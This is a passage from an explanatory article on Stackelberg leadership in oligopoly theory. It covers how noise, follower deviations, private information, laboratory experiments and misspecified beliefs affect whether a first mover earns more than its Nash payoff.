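Suppose the follower misreads the leader's quantity one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader makes 6, then when it sees 4, it concludes that it has misread and still makes 3. But if the follower makes 3 whatever it sees, the leader does better to make 4 and earn 20, so the follower's belief would be wrong. If the follower is instead certain that the leader makes 4, it treats a 6 as a misreading and makes 4, and the leader's best choice is also 4. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither firm randomises, and it gives both firms their Nash payoffs. The same reasoning holds if the follower errs one time in a million. A leader that makes 6 in such a market, because it expects the follower to believe what it sees, earns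 about 12.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which firms choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the leader makes 6 units 99% of the time and 4 units 1% of the time. When the follower sees 4, it is equally likely to be right or wrong, because the leader makes 4 as rarely as the follower misreads 6. The follower loses 1 by making 3 when it should make 4, or the reverse, so it is indifferent between them. If it makes 3 about 49% of the time after seeing 4, and always after seeing 6, the leader is also indifferent between its two quantities, and neither firm can gain by changing its plan. The leader earns 17.97 on average, and with an error rate of 10% a similar equilibrium still gives it 17.6.

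A second mixed equilibrium lies close to the Nash outcome, so the reply also needs a way to choose among the three equilibria. Van Damme and Hurkens combined parts of two theories of equilibrium selection, one by Harsanyi and Selten and the other by Harsanyi alone, and the combination selects the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Play in Huck and Müller's experiment also moved towards that outcome. Bagwell's conclusion is much weaker once it applies only to firms that never randomise, though a sceptic might object that no leader has a positive reason to randomise in exactly the proportions the equilibrium requires.

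The form of the noise also matters. In Bagwell's argument, the follower might observe any quantity, whatever the leader produced, so it can always attribute an unexpected observation to error. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, studied Maggi's 1999 model, in which the follower's reading always falls within a band around the true quantity. The only pure-strategy Nash outcome is again the Cournot one, but it can require the follower to produce its Cournot quantity even after a reading that shows the leader did not produce its own. They excluded such responses by requiring the follower's choice to be rational after every reading it might get. They proved that in every remaining equilibrium, the leader's expected payoff approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the band narrows.

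In the running example, suppose the reading is never off by more than 0.1. After the leader makes 6, the follower knows that the true quantity is between 5.8 and 6.2, so it makes at most 3.1 and the leader earns at least 17.4. A maximum error of a third of a unit would still guarantee the leader 16. The firms have to randomise in these equilibria. If the leader made a fixed quantity above 4, the follower would respond the same way to almost every reading that quantity could produce, and the leader could cut its output slightly without the follower reacting.

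The reply by van Damme and Hurkens extends to many players, though not to every game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, apart from games with special coincidences among the payoffs, a game with small noise has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found an exception in which the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price. In that case, no mixed equilibrium of the noisy game comes close to the outcome with perfect observation.

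A follower may also fail to observe the leader's output because checking it costs something. If the follower is sure the leader makes 6, it learns nothing by checking, so it won't pay even a small amount to do so, and a leader that nobody checks would rather make 4.5. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in standard quantity and price games, a small cost of checking reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the follower could not check. The leader's advantage returns if players are less than fully rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones but not always the best, because the leader's output then varies a little and the follower has a reason to check it.

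Sometimes the follower learns only a range. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders that can commit to a set of actions but not to a single one. Suppose firm 1 can commit only to making at least 5 units or to making less than 5. If it commits to at least 5, the follower expects exactly 5, since the leader would prefer to make less, and answers with 3.5, so the leader earns 17.5. Bizzotto and colleagues proved that when the available sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals like these, its payoff stays between the Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, which may overlap or have gaps, its payoff can fall below the lowest Cournot payoff. That can't happen in the running example, because one of the sets must contain 4, and if the leader commits to that set, it makes 4 in the only equilibrium.

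### When the follower responds differently

A leader may also be right about demand, its role and whether the follower sees its output, but wrong about how the follower will respond. If the leader makes 6 units and the follower makes r, the leader earns 6(6 − r). This is less than the Nash profit of 16 if r exceeds 3⅓, which is only a third of a unit above the follower's best response. If the follower cuts its output by a quarter of a unit, rather than half a unit, for each unit the leader makes beyond 4, it makes 3.5 units and the leader earns 15.

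The follower has little reason to avoid such a deviation. Making 3⅓ units instead of 3 lowers its profit from 9 to 8.89 and lowers the leader's profit by 2. In general, making d extra units lowers the follower's profit by d² and the leader's by 6d. The leader's gain from moving first therefore depends on the follower choosing its quantity precisely, even though small errors hardly affect the follower's profit.

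The danger is worse in some games. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) considers leaders that can commit to random choices among a finite number of actions. In almost all such games, the leader's best commitment is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it is random. Near an unstable commitment, a follower that gives up only a tiny part of its payoff can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds a similar weakness when the follower must learn the commitment from a limited number of observations. The leader can remedy this by shifting its commitment slightly, so that the response it wants remains best for the follower even if the follower misjudges the commitment a little. As the number of observations grows, the leader's payoff approaches the Stackelberg payoff.

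The quantity game has no such cliff, because the leader's 6 units are a single action and the follower's best response changes smoothly around it. For the same reason, caution gains the leader little. If the follower might make up to e units more than its best response, the leader's best worst-case quantity is 6 − e. When e is a third, making 5⅔ units guarantees the leader a profit of at least 16.06, compared with 16 if it makes 6. Planning for the worst case is more natural with several followers, who may have more than one equilibrium among themselves. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), the leader does not know which equilibrium the followers will play, and chooses its action as though they will play the one that is worst for it.

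Whether a leader has fallen below Nash can depend on why the follower makes more than expected. Suppose the follower's unit cost is 2 lower than the leader thinks, which gives the follower a margin of 14. When the leader makes 6 units, the follower makes 4, and the leader earns 12. With those costs, the leader would earn only 11.1 at the Nash equilibrium, so moving first has still helped it. It would earn less than at Nash only if the follower's margin exceeded 15. If the follower instead makes 4 units out of spite or carelessness, the leader still earns 12, but its Nash payoff is 16 because the follower's unit cost is what the leader thought.

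So far, no false belief has earned the leader more than the truth would. None can when the leader moves only once and the follower responds in the same way whatever the leader believes, because a leader with a correct belief already picks the quantity that earns it the most. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) showed that a false belief can do better when the leader plans over several periods and then revises its plan. They studied a linear-quadratic game in which both players steer a shared system and try to keep their costs low. In one five-period example, the leader plans for the whole game, then plans again after three periods. Its total cost is 1,493.9 with a correct belief about the follower and 1,390.6 with a particular wrong belief held throughout.

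The wrong belief happened to do better in the first three periods (1,227.7 against 1,443.2, where lower is better) and did worse afterwards (162.9 against 50.7). The correct belief led to a plan that was best over all five periods but need not have been best over the first three, and the leader abandoned it after three. This is the familiar problem of a leader wanting to revise its choice after the follower has responded. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran batches of 1,000 simulations of two players avoiding a collision. Wrong beliefs sometimes gave the lowest cost when the follower was trying to track the leader or avoid it. On average, though, the correct belief came closest to the lowest cost, and the wrong ones were often far off.

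### When a leader with correct beliefs still loses

A leader can also fall below its Nash payoff because it knows more than the follower. Suppose the leader knows the margin is 12 but the follower doesn't. The leader would like the follower to think demand is low. If the follower believed the margin was 10, the leader could make 7 units, the follower would make only 1.5, and the leader would earn 24.5. *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider*, a 2026 paper, studies leaders that can plant such a false value. It uses the term "misperception Stackelberg equilibrium" for the case where the false value exists but the leader cannot change it.

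A follower that understands the leader's motive is harder to mislead. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, analysed a leader whose output reveals what it knows about demand. The leader cuts its output to make demand look low, but the follower expects this and correctly works out what the leader knows, so the leader produces too little for no benefit. Gal-Or found that the follower earns more than the leader in a wide range of cases.

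Janssen and Maasland (1997), in *On the Unique D1 Equilibrium in the Stackelberg Model with Asymmetric Information*, worked out the leader's output for identical goods with a slope of 1. The follower knows only that the margin lies in some range, with a top value of m_H. If the leader makes an unexpected quantity, the follower attributes it to the demand for which the leader has the strongest reason to choose that quantity. Under this rule there is a single equilibrium, in which the leader's quantity q and the true margin m satisfy

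m = 2q(1 + ln(m_H/(2q))).

If the true margin m is the highest possible, m_H, the leader produces m/2, as it would with an informed follower. Otherwise it produces less. With m = 12 and m_H = 16, the leader produces 3.06 units and earns 13.7, while the follower produces 4.47 and earns 20.0. The leader knows that 6 units would be best if the follower were informed. But if it produced 6, the follower would infer a margin of 15.5 and produce 4.7, and the leader would earn 7.6.

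Extra output from the leader now has two effects on the follower. It leaves less room in the market, which gives the follower a reason to produce less, but the follower also takes it as a sign that demand is high, which is a reason to produce more. When the second effect is stronger, the follower's response slopes upward, even though the goods are identical and the firms set quantities. Janssen and Maasland proved that the leader earns less than the follower exactly when the true margin is below about 0.91 of the highest possible one. At that threshold the two effects cancel, so the leader produces its Nash quantity and earns its Nash payoff. With a true margin of 12, the leader therefore earns less than its Nash payoff of 16 whenever the follower thinks the margin could be above 13.2.

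In Gal-Or's setting the follower also has its own signal, so once it infers the leader's signal it knows more than the leader. *Information leakage and Stackelberg leadership in Cournot competition* (Luo, 2015) separates this information leak from the leader's cost of signalling. Gal-Or's result that the follower always produces and earns more than the leader assumes that each firm's output is a linear function of what it knows. Luo found that this result holds only if demand has no upper or lower limit. When demand can take only a few separate values, the cost of signalling rises with the number of values.

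*One-Leader and Multiple-Follower Stackelberg Games with Private Information* (Nakamura, 2014) keeps the linear rules and finds a threshold in ρ, the weight that the follower gives to the leader's signal and its own prior beliefs rather than to its own signal. With one follower and an expected margin of 12, the leader makes 6(1 − ρ) units on average and the follower makes 3(1 + ρ). These are the Stackelberg quantities at ρ = 0, and both firms make 4 units at ρ = ⅓. Above ⅓, the leader is worse off than the follower. Competition among several followers can push the leader out of the market, and two followers are enough if ρ is at least 0.6.

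Better information for both firms does not restore the leader's advantage. If both signals become almost perfect at the same rate, ρ approaches ½. With a true margin of 12, the leader then makes 3 units and earns 13.5, while the follower makes 4.5 units and earns 20.25. The leader's profit jumps to 18 if both firms know demand exactly. Cumbul (2021), in *Stackelberg versus Cournot oligopoly with private information*, found the same kind of jump in markets with more firms, and found that the last firm to move earns more than the first when there are at most four firms.

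## Do leaders earn more in laboratory markets?

In laboratory quantity markets, leaders usually earn more than their followers but less than the Nash payoff, because many followers respond to a large output by producing more than their best response. Leaders have earned more than the Nash payoff in a few designs, mainly those where each player had only two actions or the firms met just once.

Most of the experiments use the same market, with a highest price of 30 and a unit cost of 6, so the margin is 24, double that of the running example. At the Nash equilibrium each firm makes 8 units and earns 64. A Stackelberg leader makes 12 and earns 72, while its follower makes 6 and earns 36. Subjects choose a whole number of units, usually from 3 to 15, and read their profits from a table.

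### Markets with a fixed leader

The basic comparison comes from *Stackelberg beats Cournot*, by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann (2001). According to *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition*, Hildenbrand's (2010) survey of these experiments, 134 students played ten rounds with pen and paper. They played either as leader and follower or by choosing at the same time, and either with random partners or with the same partner throughout.

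In Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), *To commit or not to commit*, firms with random partners that chose simultaneously produced 8.07 units on average, very close to the Nash quantity. Leaders averaged 10.19 units instead of the predicted 12, and followers 8.32 instead of 6. These averages, together with the spread of choices around them, imply profits of roughly 50 for leaders and 42 for followers. Simultaneous movers earned roughly 61, close to the theoretical 64, so leaders earned less than simultaneous movers did in both theory and practice. In the units of the running example, leaders earned about 12.5, compared with 15 for simultaneous movers. Buyers gained from the higher total output, which is the sense in which Stackelberg "beats" Cournot in the title.

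Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist*, repeated the leader–follower market with 324 students in Tilburg. Each firm was either one person or a team of three who had to agree by electronic chat. Firms played either one round or 15, with random rematching. Some followers saw the leader's output before choosing. Others wrote down a reply in advance to each of the 13 outputs the leader might choose.

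| Market | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg prediction | 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| 1 round, individuals | 9.1 | 8.1 | 59.8 | 53.9 |
| 1 round, teams | 9.3 | 7.7 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| 1 round, individuals, replies in advance | 9.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 49.6 |
| 1 round, teams, replies in advance | 10.7 | 7.0 | 69.3 | 45.3 |
| 15 rounds, individuals | 10.4 | 7.8 | 57.6 | 43.3 |
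| 15 rounds, teams | 8.4 | 8.0 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| 15 rounds, individuals, replies in advance | 9.3 | 8.0 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| 15 rounds, teams, replies in advance | 8.7 | 8.2 | 59.1 | 56.0 |

The 15-round figures leave out the first two rounds. Leaders earned more than followers in all eight versions but less than 64 in six of them. The two exceptions are one-round markets with replies in advance, which had only nine and six pairs of firms. The experiment had no simultaneous markets to compare with, but simultaneous movers earned 61 in the 2001 experiment. The one-round teams who moved in sequence also earned slightly more than that. Leaders in the 15-round markets earned less than both benchmarks.

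### Markets where firms choose when to move

Huck and colleagues also let firms decide whether to lead. They used the game in which each firm either commits early to a quantity or waits to see what its rival did, for which theory favours the two Stackelberg outcomes. Thirty students in Berlin played it for 30 rounds with random partners. Only 24 of 445 markets (5.4%) ended in a Stackelberg equilibrium, against 64 (14.4%) in the Cournot one. Early movers chose the leader's quantity of 12 in 53 cases out of 543, and the average earnings from each early choice suggest why they avoided it:

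| Early output | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 55.0 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 53.5 |

These averages combine firms that made 12 and met a harsh follower with firms that made 12 and met another early mover. A simpler version separates the two cases. In it, 40 other students played ten rounds and could choose only 6, 8 or 12 units. In the 94 markets with a leader and a follower, leaders averaged 59.7 and followers 57.4, calculated from the full count of outcomes. In markets where both firms waited and then chose simultaneously, firms averaged 65.5. Leaders who made 12 got the best response of 6 in only 10 of 27 markets. Fourteen followers answered with 8, and three answered with 12, which left both firms with nothing. Those 27 leaders averaged 51.6, while leaders who made 8 averaged 64.4.

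In the equal-cost experiment by Fonseca and colleagues, firms first announced when they would produce, so in equilibrium both would move early and play Nash. Fifty students in London played 30 rounds with random partners, and 20 played in fixed pairs. With random partners, the share of early choices rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. When one firm led, both firms earned significantly less than firms that moved at the same time. In the middle ten rounds, leaders averaged 10.3 units and followers 8.9, although the best response to 10.3 is below 7.

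When firms choose their own timing, they also sort themselves into roles, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Nine of the students waited in at least 22 rounds, and they were more aggressive than the average follower. In fixed pairs, leaders' output fell to 8.5 and followers' to 7.7 in the last ten rounds. At those averages a leader earns 66, slightly above the Nash payoff, but only because both firms are limiting their output.

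The two timing experiments gave similar results even though theory predicts leadership in one and simultaneous play in the other. Both firms made exactly 8 units in 14.4% of markets when they could commit or wait, and in 16.0% when they announced their timing.

Perhaps identical firms can't settle who should lead. Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), in *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, tested this by giving one firm a unit cost of 6 and the other 8. In theory, the efficient firm should then lead and produce 13 units. Thirty students played the timing game for 20 rounds with random partners, and 30 more played a simultaneous version. The efficient firm led in 94 of 300 markets and the other firm in 53. When the efficient firm moved early, it produced 8.99 units on average, almost exactly its Nash quantity of 9.

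Based on the followers' average reply to each output, efficient leaders earned about 67 on average, compared with 72 at the Nash equilibrium in the students' payoff table. But the 18 who took a modest lead, making 10 or 11 units, averaged almost 75, because followers mostly chose their best response to those outputs. The 11 who took a full lead, making 12 or 13, averaged about 50. In this market, only a modest lead earned more than the Nash equilibrium, though the groups are small.

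### Two actions and a noisy signal

Leaders did much better in Huck and Müller's test of Bagwell's argument that slight noise in the follower's observation destroys the leader's advantage. Their 142 subjects played a game with two actions for each player, one from the Cournot equilibrium and one from the Stackelberg equilibrium. Nobody met the same opponent twice. The payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first, were:

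| | Follower plays Stackelberg | Follower plays Cournot |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Stackelberg | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays Cournot | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower's signal was always right in one version, wrong 1% of the time in another and wrong 10% of the time in a third. Most sessions lasted five rounds, and an extra session with 10% noise lasted ten. The shares of the four outcomes imply that leaders averaged about 4.2 marks without noise, 4.4 with 1% noise and 4.2 with 10%. These averages are well above the Nash payoff of 3.20 but below the Stackelberg payoff of 4.80.

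With 10% noise in the signal, half or more of the leaders began with the Cournot action, as Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts, but they moved away from it with experience. Followers tended to treat the signal as accurate and best respond to it, and leaders learned to rely on this. In the noisy versions, followers chose the Cournot action only 7.5% of the time after a signal that the leader had played Stackelberg.

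The game was designed to discourage fairness, since no outcome gave the players equal payoffs. Punishment was also expensive, because a follower had to give up 1.60 marks to reduce the leader's payoff by 3.20. In the standard quantity market, a follower facing 12 units can make 8 instead of 6, losing 4 points while the leader loses 24. Hildenbrand reports that when Güth, Müller and Spiegel ran a noisy market with 20 quantities for each firm, the results largely matched those of the ordinary leader–follower experiments. The success of leaders in the two-action game is therefore weak evidence about markets where a follower can punish by small amounts.

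### Why followers make too much

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion gives a follower a reason to pay for punishment. The follower subtracts from its own profit α times the amount by which the leader is ahead of it, or β times the amount by which the leader is behind. Müller and Tan use a version that Lau and Leung worked out for this market. If the leader makes q units, the follower's preferred reply is

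12 − q/(2(1 − β)) when q is small,

q when q is near the Nash quantity,

12 − q/(2(1 + α)) when q is large.

When α and β are zero, this is the ordinary best response. Otherwise, the follower's output falls, then rises, then falls again as the leader's output increases. Followers who wrote out all their replies in the 15-round markets showed this pattern on average, with their output falling until the leader made 7, rising until the leader made 11 or 12, and then falling again.

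Very little envy removes the leader's gain. If α is 1/8, so that being 8 points behind feels as bad as losing 1 point, the follower responds to 12 units by making 6⅔, and the leader earns exactly 64. (This corresponds to the follower output of 3⅓ in the running example, at which the leader no longer gains by making 6 units.) Treating all followers as alike, Müller and Tan estimate α at about 0.30 and β at about 0.22 for individuals who moved in sequence over 15 rounds. Against such a follower, a leader would earn 55 by making 12 units, 58 by making 10, 64 by making 8 and 66 by making 7.

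So an informed leader earns at least its Nash payoff even against an envious follower, because the follower still responds to 8 units by producing 8. A leader who produces 12 is acting on a wrong belief about its follower. With the right belief, it would produce slightly less than the Nash quantity, and the follower would reward it.

Followers might instead punish in order to teach. Although partners changed every round, individuals in the 15-round markets played in groups of six with three leaders, so a follower was likely to meet the same leader again. Müller and Tan looked at what 18 individual followers planned to do in the last two rounds. Five simply best responded and two more nearly did. In round 14, two others roughly best responded to small outputs (below 8 units for one and below 9 for the other) but not to larger ones. In round 15, when there were no later rounds to influence,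 they best responded to every output. Another two followed this pattern less clearly. Teaching can't be the whole explanation, because followers in the one-round markets also made somewhat more than their best response to outputs above 8.

The mix of motives may also explain why teams departed further from best responses than individuals did over 15 rounds. Müller and Tan suggest that members who wanted to teach and members who cared about fairness united in the chat against those who wanted to maximise profit in each round. In a single round, members who would otherwise want to teach have no reason to punish, so they side with the profit maximisers.

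Mistakes are an alternative explanation to both accounts. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) modelled the game of committing or waiting with players who reason for different numbers of steps. For realistic numbers of steps, the model rules out the Stackelberg equilibria and allows commitments between the Cournot and Stackelberg quantities. If players also make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, the model can explain the most important features of the data.

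A follower's mistakes can also look like punishment. A follower choosing blindly from 3 to 15 would make 9 units on average, which is too many against a leader making 12 and too few against a leader making 3. But such errors can only flatten the follower's response, not make it slope upwards, because missing the best response by d units lowers the follower's profit by d² whatever the leader did. In the 30-round sessions of Huck and colleagues, followers' output fell by 0.15 for each extra unit from the leader in the first half and rose by 0.44 in the second. The fitted line for the second half gives a reply of almost 10 to a leader making 12, which leaves the leader with a profit of about 25. Followers moved away from the best response as they gained experience, which is hard to explain by confusion.

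Inequality aversion is harder to tell apart from reciprocity, the wish to repay kind or greedy treatment, because a leader that makes 12 units both gets ahead of its follower and behaves greedily. Müller and Tan fitted a model of each motive, and both models showed teams further from pure profit maximisation than individuals over 15 rounds. In the experiment with unequal costs, followers mostly best responded. Fonseca and colleagues suggest they did so because the cost difference had already made the firms unequal, which hints at inequality aversion rather than reciprocity.

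Evidence from price competition supports the same conclusion. When prices are strategic complements, a follower should earn more than its leader, so it can best respond without falling behind in earnings. Hildenbrand describes an experiment by Kübler and Müller with 120 students. Median prices with random partners matched the Stackelberg prediction in the last five rounds, and followers earned more than leaders on average.

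### How far this carries to real firms

The stakes were small. In the 30-round sessions of Huck and colleagues, 10 points were worth one mark, and the experimenters paid for three randomly drawn rounds. In a paid round, a leader could earn 0.80 marks more from perfect leadership than from Nash play, and a follower could punish the leader at a cost of 0.40 marks. Hildenbrand argues that, with incentives this weak, the results cast doubt on the Stackelberg model but don't refute it. He cites an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which two players each name a number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one also pays a penalty to the other. The only equilibrium is for both to name 180, whatever the penalty, but about 80% of players chose 180 when the penalty was 180 and about 10% did when it was 5.

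Weak incentives can't easily explain the whole gap between leaders' behavior and the theory's predictions. As Fonseca and colleagues point out, profits are just as flat near the best response when firms choose simultaneously, yet play with random partners in those games usually settles close to the Nash equilibrium.

The rules of these experiments also make the leader's output irreversible and, except in the noisy games, let the follower see it exactly. Real firms have to secure these conditions themselves, so the experiments can test how followers react to a commitment but not how often firms manage to make one.

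The evidence is also narrow. Hildenbrand counted only a few experiments comparing the two kinds of market, and Hörtnagl (2019), in *Competing for market shares*, still described experimental work on commitment as scarce. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) used language models as firms and ran three older GPT models three times each against a rival that always produced its Nash quantity. That rival never reacts, so a firm could gain nothing by moving first against it.

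Managers of real firms may punish leaders more or less than students do. A student who punishes a leader gives up their own earnings, while a manager gives up the owners' profits. Hildenbrand notes that large firms usually separate ownership from management, and that theorists have shown how owners can use a manager's contract as a commitment. A manager whose bonus depends on sales would respond to a leader's large output by producing more than the profit-maximising quantity, even without any sense of fairness, and the leader would lose just as much as from deliberate punishment.

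## What is the most an entrant can earn against residents who best respond to it?

A leader's advantage usually comes from moving first. But a firm that chooses at the same time as its rival can also earn a leader's payoff, if a fixed belief makes it produce more than the Nash quantity and its rival has learned to expect this. No belief lets the firm earn more than a leader with correct beliefs would.

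### Residents and entrants

He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study a large population whose members repeatedly meet in random pairs to play a game. Nearly all of them are residents, the established type, who here have correct beliefs. The rest are entrants, a new type that may believe anything. The two players in a pair choose at the same time, but each can see the other's type and knows from experience what that type will do. He and Libgober (2022), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of the paper, compare the types to hedge funds with different philosophies. Funds advertise their philosophies to clients, so their rivals know them too, but a technical analyst doesn't come to believe in efficient markets by trading against someone who does.

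A type's fitness is the true average payoff its players earn over all their matches, which may differ from the payoff they think they are getting. Types with higher fitness slowly become more common, for instance because new entrepreneurs copy the way of thinking that has made the most money. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach because selection works on what determines the players' choices (here their beliefs) rather than directly on the choices.

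A player's model is the set of beliefs about the game that it is able to hold. The player adopts the belief in its model that best fits the outcomes it has seen, and then best responds to each type of rival as if that belief were true. He and Libgober measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

ln(true probability of the outcome / its probability under the belief)

over the outcomes that actually occur. This is zero if the belief gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. A misspecified model leaves out the true game, so even its best belief may fit badly. A dogmatic model contains a single belief, so its holder learns nothing about the game from the outcomes, though it still learns how its rivals play.

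Suppose entrants make up a share ε of the population. In equilibrium, each type holds the best-fitting belief in its model and best responds under it. The residents are evolutionarily stable against an entrant model if, for every ε below some threshold, at least one equilibrium exists and the residents' fitness is at least as high as the entrants' in every equilibrium. They are evolutionarily fragile if at least one equilibrium exists and their fitness is strictly lower in every equilibrium. Residents can be neither stable nor fragile when the entrants do better in some equilibria but not in others.

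### Why the Stackelberg payoff is the limit

Whatever an entrant believes, it produces some quantity q in equilibrium against a resident. The resident expects q, knows the true market and best responds, so it produces R(q). The entrant therefore earns u(q, R(q)), which is what a Stackelberg leader would earn by producing q. The Stackelberg payoff is the most a leader can earn with any q, so the entrant can't earn more than that.

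The proof does not depend on why the entrant chooses its quantity, so the limit is the same whether the entrant misjudges demand, enjoys outselling its rivals or follows an old habit. The entrant also does not have to move first, because the resident responds to the quantity it has learned to expect, and the entrant's belief keeps the entrant from cutting back.

In the market with m = 12 and b = g = 1, an entrant that makes q units against residents who best respond to it earns ½·q(12 − q), which is at most 18. Producing at random doesn't raise this limit. If the entrant's output varies around an average of q, residents best respond to the average, and the entrant earns an average of ½·q(12 − q) minus the variance of its output. For example, an entrant that makes 4 or 8 units with equal chances earns 14 on average, while one that always makes 6 earns 18.

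When entrants are very rare, residents mostly meet each other and earn 16 each at the Nash equilibrium, so the entrants' fitness can exceed theirs by at most about 18 − 16 = 2. How rare entrants must be to stay ahead depends on what they do when they meet each other. If they always make 6 units, they earn nothing when they meet, and they stay ahead only while their share of the population is below 2/11, or about 18%.

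The entrant earns less than the Nash payoff if its belief takes its output outside the range from 4 to 8 units, but a small error in the right direction is enough for some gain. In the running example, an entrant whose distorted view leads it to make 4.1 units earns 16.2. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) showed that in nearly all games, whichever way a player's view of its own payoffs is distorted, some amount of that distortion raises its actual payoff, because opponents change how they play.

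Entrants do not necessarily earn more by considering more possibilities than the residents do. If their model contains every belief in the residents' model plus some others, there is an equilibrium in which the entrants learn the truth, play as the residents do and earn the same. A correct model is therefore never fragile against an extension of itself, as He and Libgober conclude. Entrants can earn more in every equilibrium only if the residents can hold some belief that the entrants cannot.

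### Ties among best responses

Outside the linear-quadratic game, the resident may have several best responses, and the entrant's payoff then depends on which one it picks. Let B(σ) be the set of the resident's best responses to a strategy σ, which may be random. The entrant can never earn more than the highest leader payoff,

max over σ of (max over r in B(σ) of u(σ, r)),

which assumes that every tie goes its way. If ties may go against it, what it can secure, or at least come arbitrarily close to securing, is the lowest leader payoff,

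sup over σ of (min over r in B(σ) of u(σ, r)).

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) treats this lower figure as the value of commitment to the leader.

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that, when leaders can randomise, the two payoffs are equal in generic games, meaning all games except those with special coincidences among the payoffs. *Pure or Unstable* explains how to interpret the result: the leader can shift its strategy slightly so that the response it wants becomes the only best one. Here is a small example, with the entrant's payoff first:

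| | Resident plays Left | Resident plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Entrant plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If residents know that the entrant plays Up and Down equally often, they are indifferent between Left and Right. The entrant earns 3.5 if they choose Right and 1.5 if they choose Left. If the entrant instead plays Down 51% of the time, Right is the residents' only best response and the entrant earns 3.49. This does not work if residents earn the same from Left and Right whatever the entrant does. The highest leader payoff is then 4 and the lowest is 2.

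Ties are even less of a problem when the entrant doesn't randomise. *Pure or Unstable* shows that, for almost all payoffs the residents might have, they have exactly one best response to each single action. He and Libgober nevertheless break ties against the leader when they define the Stackelberg payoff. This suits their definition of fragility, under which an entrant has to do better than the residents even in the equilibrium that is worst for it.

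### The illusion of control

One kind of false belief takes an entrant all the way to the limit. The entrant thinks that the outcome depends only on its own action, and He and Libgober call this belief an "illusion of control". In the running example, the entrant believes that if it makes q units, its average profit per unit will be

12 − q − (12 − q)/2 = 6 − q/2,

whatever its rival makes. The (12 − q)/2 in this formula is the resident's best response, so the entrant has mistaken its rival's reaction for a feature of demand. It thinks its total profit is q(6 − q/2), which is the leader's payoff curve, and it therefore makes 6 units.

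The illusion commits the entrant to its output, as an irreversible choice commits a leader. With the resident making 3 units, a player with correct beliefs would want to cut its output to 4.5. But the deluded entrant thinks that this would raise its unit profit only from 3 to 3.75 and lower its total profit from 18 to 16.9. It stays at 6, the resident stays at 3, and the entrant earns exactly the 3 per unit that it expected, so its matches with residents never give it a reason to doubt its belief. It sees a result it can't explain only when it meets another entrant and the price falls to cost. Even then, a dogmatic entrant has no other belief to turn to.

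A mistake about the rival can have the same effect as a mistake about the game. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) study players who misperceive their opponents' strategies, and look for pairs of biases that are best replies to each other. They found that every game has such an equilibrium in which one player holds a constant belief about its opponent and plays a Stackelberg strategy, while the opponent has correct beliefs and best responds. In the running example, the player with the constant belief would believe that its rival makes nothing, and so would make the monopoly quantity, 6. At t = 0.5, it would have to believe that its rival makes 3.43 units when the rival actually makes 4.71.

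Heller and Winter's stubborn player understands the game, so it never takes an action if another would earn more whatever the rival does. Their result therefore concerns the best commitment among the remaining actions. A player with an illusion of control could take any action, since a false belief about the game can make any action look best.

These results show that an entrant can reach the limit, but not that real firms are likely to hold the required beliefs. He and Libgober acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain which errors appear, and that something may filter out obvious ones before selection begins. But more ordinary errors can also work. An entrant that misjudges the slope of demand by the right amount also makes 6 units.

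### Two markets with different slopes

When the players face only one game, entrants gain nothing from being able to learn about it because, as He and Libgober point out, a dogmatic model can produce any steady outcome that a richer model can. Learning may matter when the players face several situations at different times. They can't observe the current situation directly, but each one lasts long enough for them to learn from its outcomes. The residents learn the truth and play the Nash equilibrium of the current game. A rare entrant can earn at most the Stackelberg payoff in each situation, so its average payoff can't exceed the average of those Stackelberg payoffs.

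Suppose that two markets are equally likely. Both have identical goods and a margin of 12, but each extra unit lowers the price by r₁ in one and by r₂ in the other. In a market with slope r, residents earn 16/r, and an entrant that makes q units earns ½·q(12 − r·q). (Above 12/r units the residents stop producing and the entrant makes a loss, so it gains nothing by going that far.) If the entrant makes the same quantity in both markets, its best choice is 6 divided by the average slope, r̄. This earns it 18/r̄ on average, while residents average 16·r̄/(r₁·r₂). The entrant does at least as well as the residents if

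9·r₁·r₂ ≥ 2(r₁ + r₂)²,

which is true exactly when the larger slope is at most twice the smaller one.

| Slopes | Residents' average | Best fixed output | Its average payoff | Average Stackelberg payoff |
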